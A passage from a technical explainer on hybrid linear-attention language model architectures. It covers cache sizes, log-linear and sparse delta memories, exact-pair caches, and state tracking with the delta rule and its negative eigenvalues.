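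According to SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, K3's cache grows by 27 KB per token, compared with 105 KB if all 93 layers used MLA. At a million tokens, that is about 27 GB instead of 105 GB. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each linear head has one 128×128 matrix. These fixed-size matrices add about 54 MB on each graphics processor.

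Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that K3 has no explicit position codes in any layer. Its linear layers are recurrent, so they process the tokens in order and can also pass position information to the softmax layers. The success of DroPE in Olmo Hybrid fits this explanation.

MiniMax, by contrast, returned to full attention with MiniMax-M2 in October 2025, after using six or seven linear layers for each softmax layer in MiniMax-01 (2025). Its engineers explained that hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests but did worse on multi-step reasoning at larger scale, and that the software for linear attention was less mature. The linear layers in MiniMax-01 had a fixed rate of decay, as RetNet's do, and RetNet had the weakest recall in Wang and colleagues' comparison. MiniMax's decision is therefore weak evidence against hybrids that use the delta rule.

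These releases show that hybrids can work at very large scale, but they can't show how well fixed-size memories recall. A developer may accept slightly worse recall in return for a smaller cache, or reject a good design because its software is slow. Released models also differ in training data and size, and developers rarely publish an otherwise identical model with full attention. All the hybrids named here keep some softmax layers, so their recall scores don't measure how well the matrices could recall alone.

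### Larger states and small exact caches

Other designs change the fixed-size memory itself. *Log-Linear Attention* (2025) divides past tokens into groups whose sizes are powers of two and gives each group its own matrix. Fifteen tokens, for example, form groups of 8, 4, 2 and 1, with the most recent token in the smallest group. When another token arrives, the groups merge as digits carry in binary counting, and all 16 tokens share one matrix. A million tokens need at most about 20 matrices per head, and training time on T tokens grows as T log T.

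For each token, the layer computes a weight for each matrix. If all the weights are equal, the matrices add up to the single matrix of ordinary linear attention. Unequal weights can suppress crosstalk from groups that don't contain the answer. The weighting mainly helps with recent tokens, because the oldest group may store half of the text or more in one matrix. For a fact in that group, removing all the other groups at most halves the number of competing pairs. The benefit is therefore smallest for distant facts, which language models have the most trouble recalling.

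Two later papers modify this design. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) argues that the original weights depend too little on the current token and computes them with a small neural network instead. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) adds a second set of groups, anchored at the start of the text.

*Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) uses sparsity to enlarge the state. In general, a write to the matrix changes only the columns where the key has a non-zero entry. If only 64 of each key's 4,096 entries are non-zero, a write changes 64 columns, as it would with an ordinary 64-entry key, but the matrix is 64 times as large. Random sparse keys also have the same average squared overlap as ordinary keys with 4,096 entries. The memory can therefore hold many more pairs without a matching increase in computation, provided the model can choose the non-zero entries efficiently and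 learns to spread them across the 4,096 positions.

*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) keeps a delta-rule matrix and adds a small cache of exact key-value pairs. The design, HOLA, decides what to cache from the size of each write:

β_t ‖v_t − W_{t−1} k_t‖

A surprising value produces a large write, while a repeated fact produces a small one and can stay in the matrix alone. When the layer reads, it adds the two results:

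y_t = W_t q_t + λ_t g_t(q_t)

Here g_t is a sharpened softmax lookup in the cache, and λ_t sets its weight.

In the earlier example of overlapping keys, the first write had size 1 and the second had size 0.6. A cache with room for one pair would keep the first, which is the pair the second write damaged. This won't always happen, because the size of a write measures how unexpected a value was, not whether it will be needed later. HOLA's cache has a fixed size, so the information bound still applies. In a long MQAR list, every pair is new and the cache can keep only a few. The method is better suited to text that is mostly predictable, with a few surprising details.

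### Keeping track of changes

Fixed-state layers can also do some tasks that are hard for softmax attention, such as state tracking, which means updating a record with each token. A simple case is parity, which is whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. A harder case is the shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps pairs of cups and the model has to track where each one ends up.

The delta rule multiplies the old matrix W by I − β k kᵀ before it writes. Suppose W is the row (5, 2), the key k is (1, −1)/√2 and the new value is 0. With β = 1, the result is (3.5, 3.5), and the original order is lost. With β = 2, the result is (2, 5), so the layer has swapped the two entries. In that case I − β k kᵀ has an eigenvalue of −1 along the key. The usual write strength β lies between 0 and 1 and never produces a negative eigenvalue, so Merrill and colleagues double β.

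The same operation tracks parity if each 1 in the string flips the sign of one stored number. Plain addition cannot track the cup swaps, because a sum is the same in any order, while swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 gives a different arrangement from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

A softmax transformer processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no such transformer can track swaps of five objects over sequences of unlimited length. Parity is easier in theory, and researchers have constructed softmax transformers that compute it, but trained transformers often fail at it on strings longer than those in their training data.

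Irie and colleagues trained models on parity with strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where guessing scores 0, DeltaNet and the synchronous hybrid both scored 100 per cent, and a transformer scored 2.2 per cent. The two delayed hybrids scored about 3 per cent, because their matrices had not yet received the latest symbols. The synchronous hybrid's score fell to 2.5 per cent when plain linear attention replaced DeltaNet.

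Merrill and colleagues studied a task that combines tracking with recall. A short program gives a list of bits and five variables that point to positions in the list, then swaps the variables many times. The model must give the bit at one variable's final position. They prove that a hybrid can solve this task at any length with one switch between Gated DeltaNet and softmax layers, in either order. A purely recurrent model eventually runs out of memory for the bits, and a pure transformer cannot follow the swaps if the conjecture holds.

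Trained models behaved as predicted. The hybrid stayed almost perfect with up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while both pure models became less accurate. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 57 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not allow negative eigenvalues, so they may not fully benefit from the delta rule's ability to track changes.

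In a separate test of recall alone, Gated DeltaNet found the right bit in 83 per cent of 64-bit lists and 68 per cent of 128-bit lists. Merrill and colleagues attribute the decline to the state's fixed size, but crosstalk or incomplete learning is a more likely cause, because eight 16-bit numbers could hold all 128 bits.

It is still unclear how much state tracking matters for ordinary text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) proposes to investigate this by looking at individual predictions. Models with recurrent layers should be better at predicting words that depend on a series of ordered changes, while attention should be better at predicting repeated names.

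### Fewer written steps

A transformer can make up for weak state tracking by writing out a chain of thought, called a scratchpad. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, proves that a hybrid can sometimes avoid this. The proof uses a task in which the model reads a string of n bits and then a position j. It must answer yes if either the bit at position j is 1 or the string contains an odd number of ones, but not both. For the string 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the number of ones is odd, so the answer is yes.

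The hybrid in the proof has one Gated DeltaNet layer and two softmax layers. The Gated DeltaNet layer tracks parity as it reads the string. One softmax layer then finds the requested position, and the other retrieves the bit there. The model needs no scratchpad, however long the string is.

To compute the parity of a string, a pure softmax model of fixed depth needs a scratchpad that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the string's length. Under Steifer's assumptions, one pass through such a model is equivalent to a shallow logic circuit of moderate size, and by a classic theorem, such circuits cannot compute parity on long strings.

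A pure Gated DeltaNet model needs at least n − 1 bits of state, and no scratchpad can reduce this. This follows from the sender-receiver game. The bound is n − 1 rather than n because, for odd n, flipping every bit in the string changes none of the answers.

The proof assumes that every stored number has a fixed precision, and that the width of the softmax model grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The Gated DeltaNet layer in the proof uses ordinary write strengths, without negative eigenvalues, but each bit must appear twice in the input so that two updates together can have the same effect as one sign change. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.
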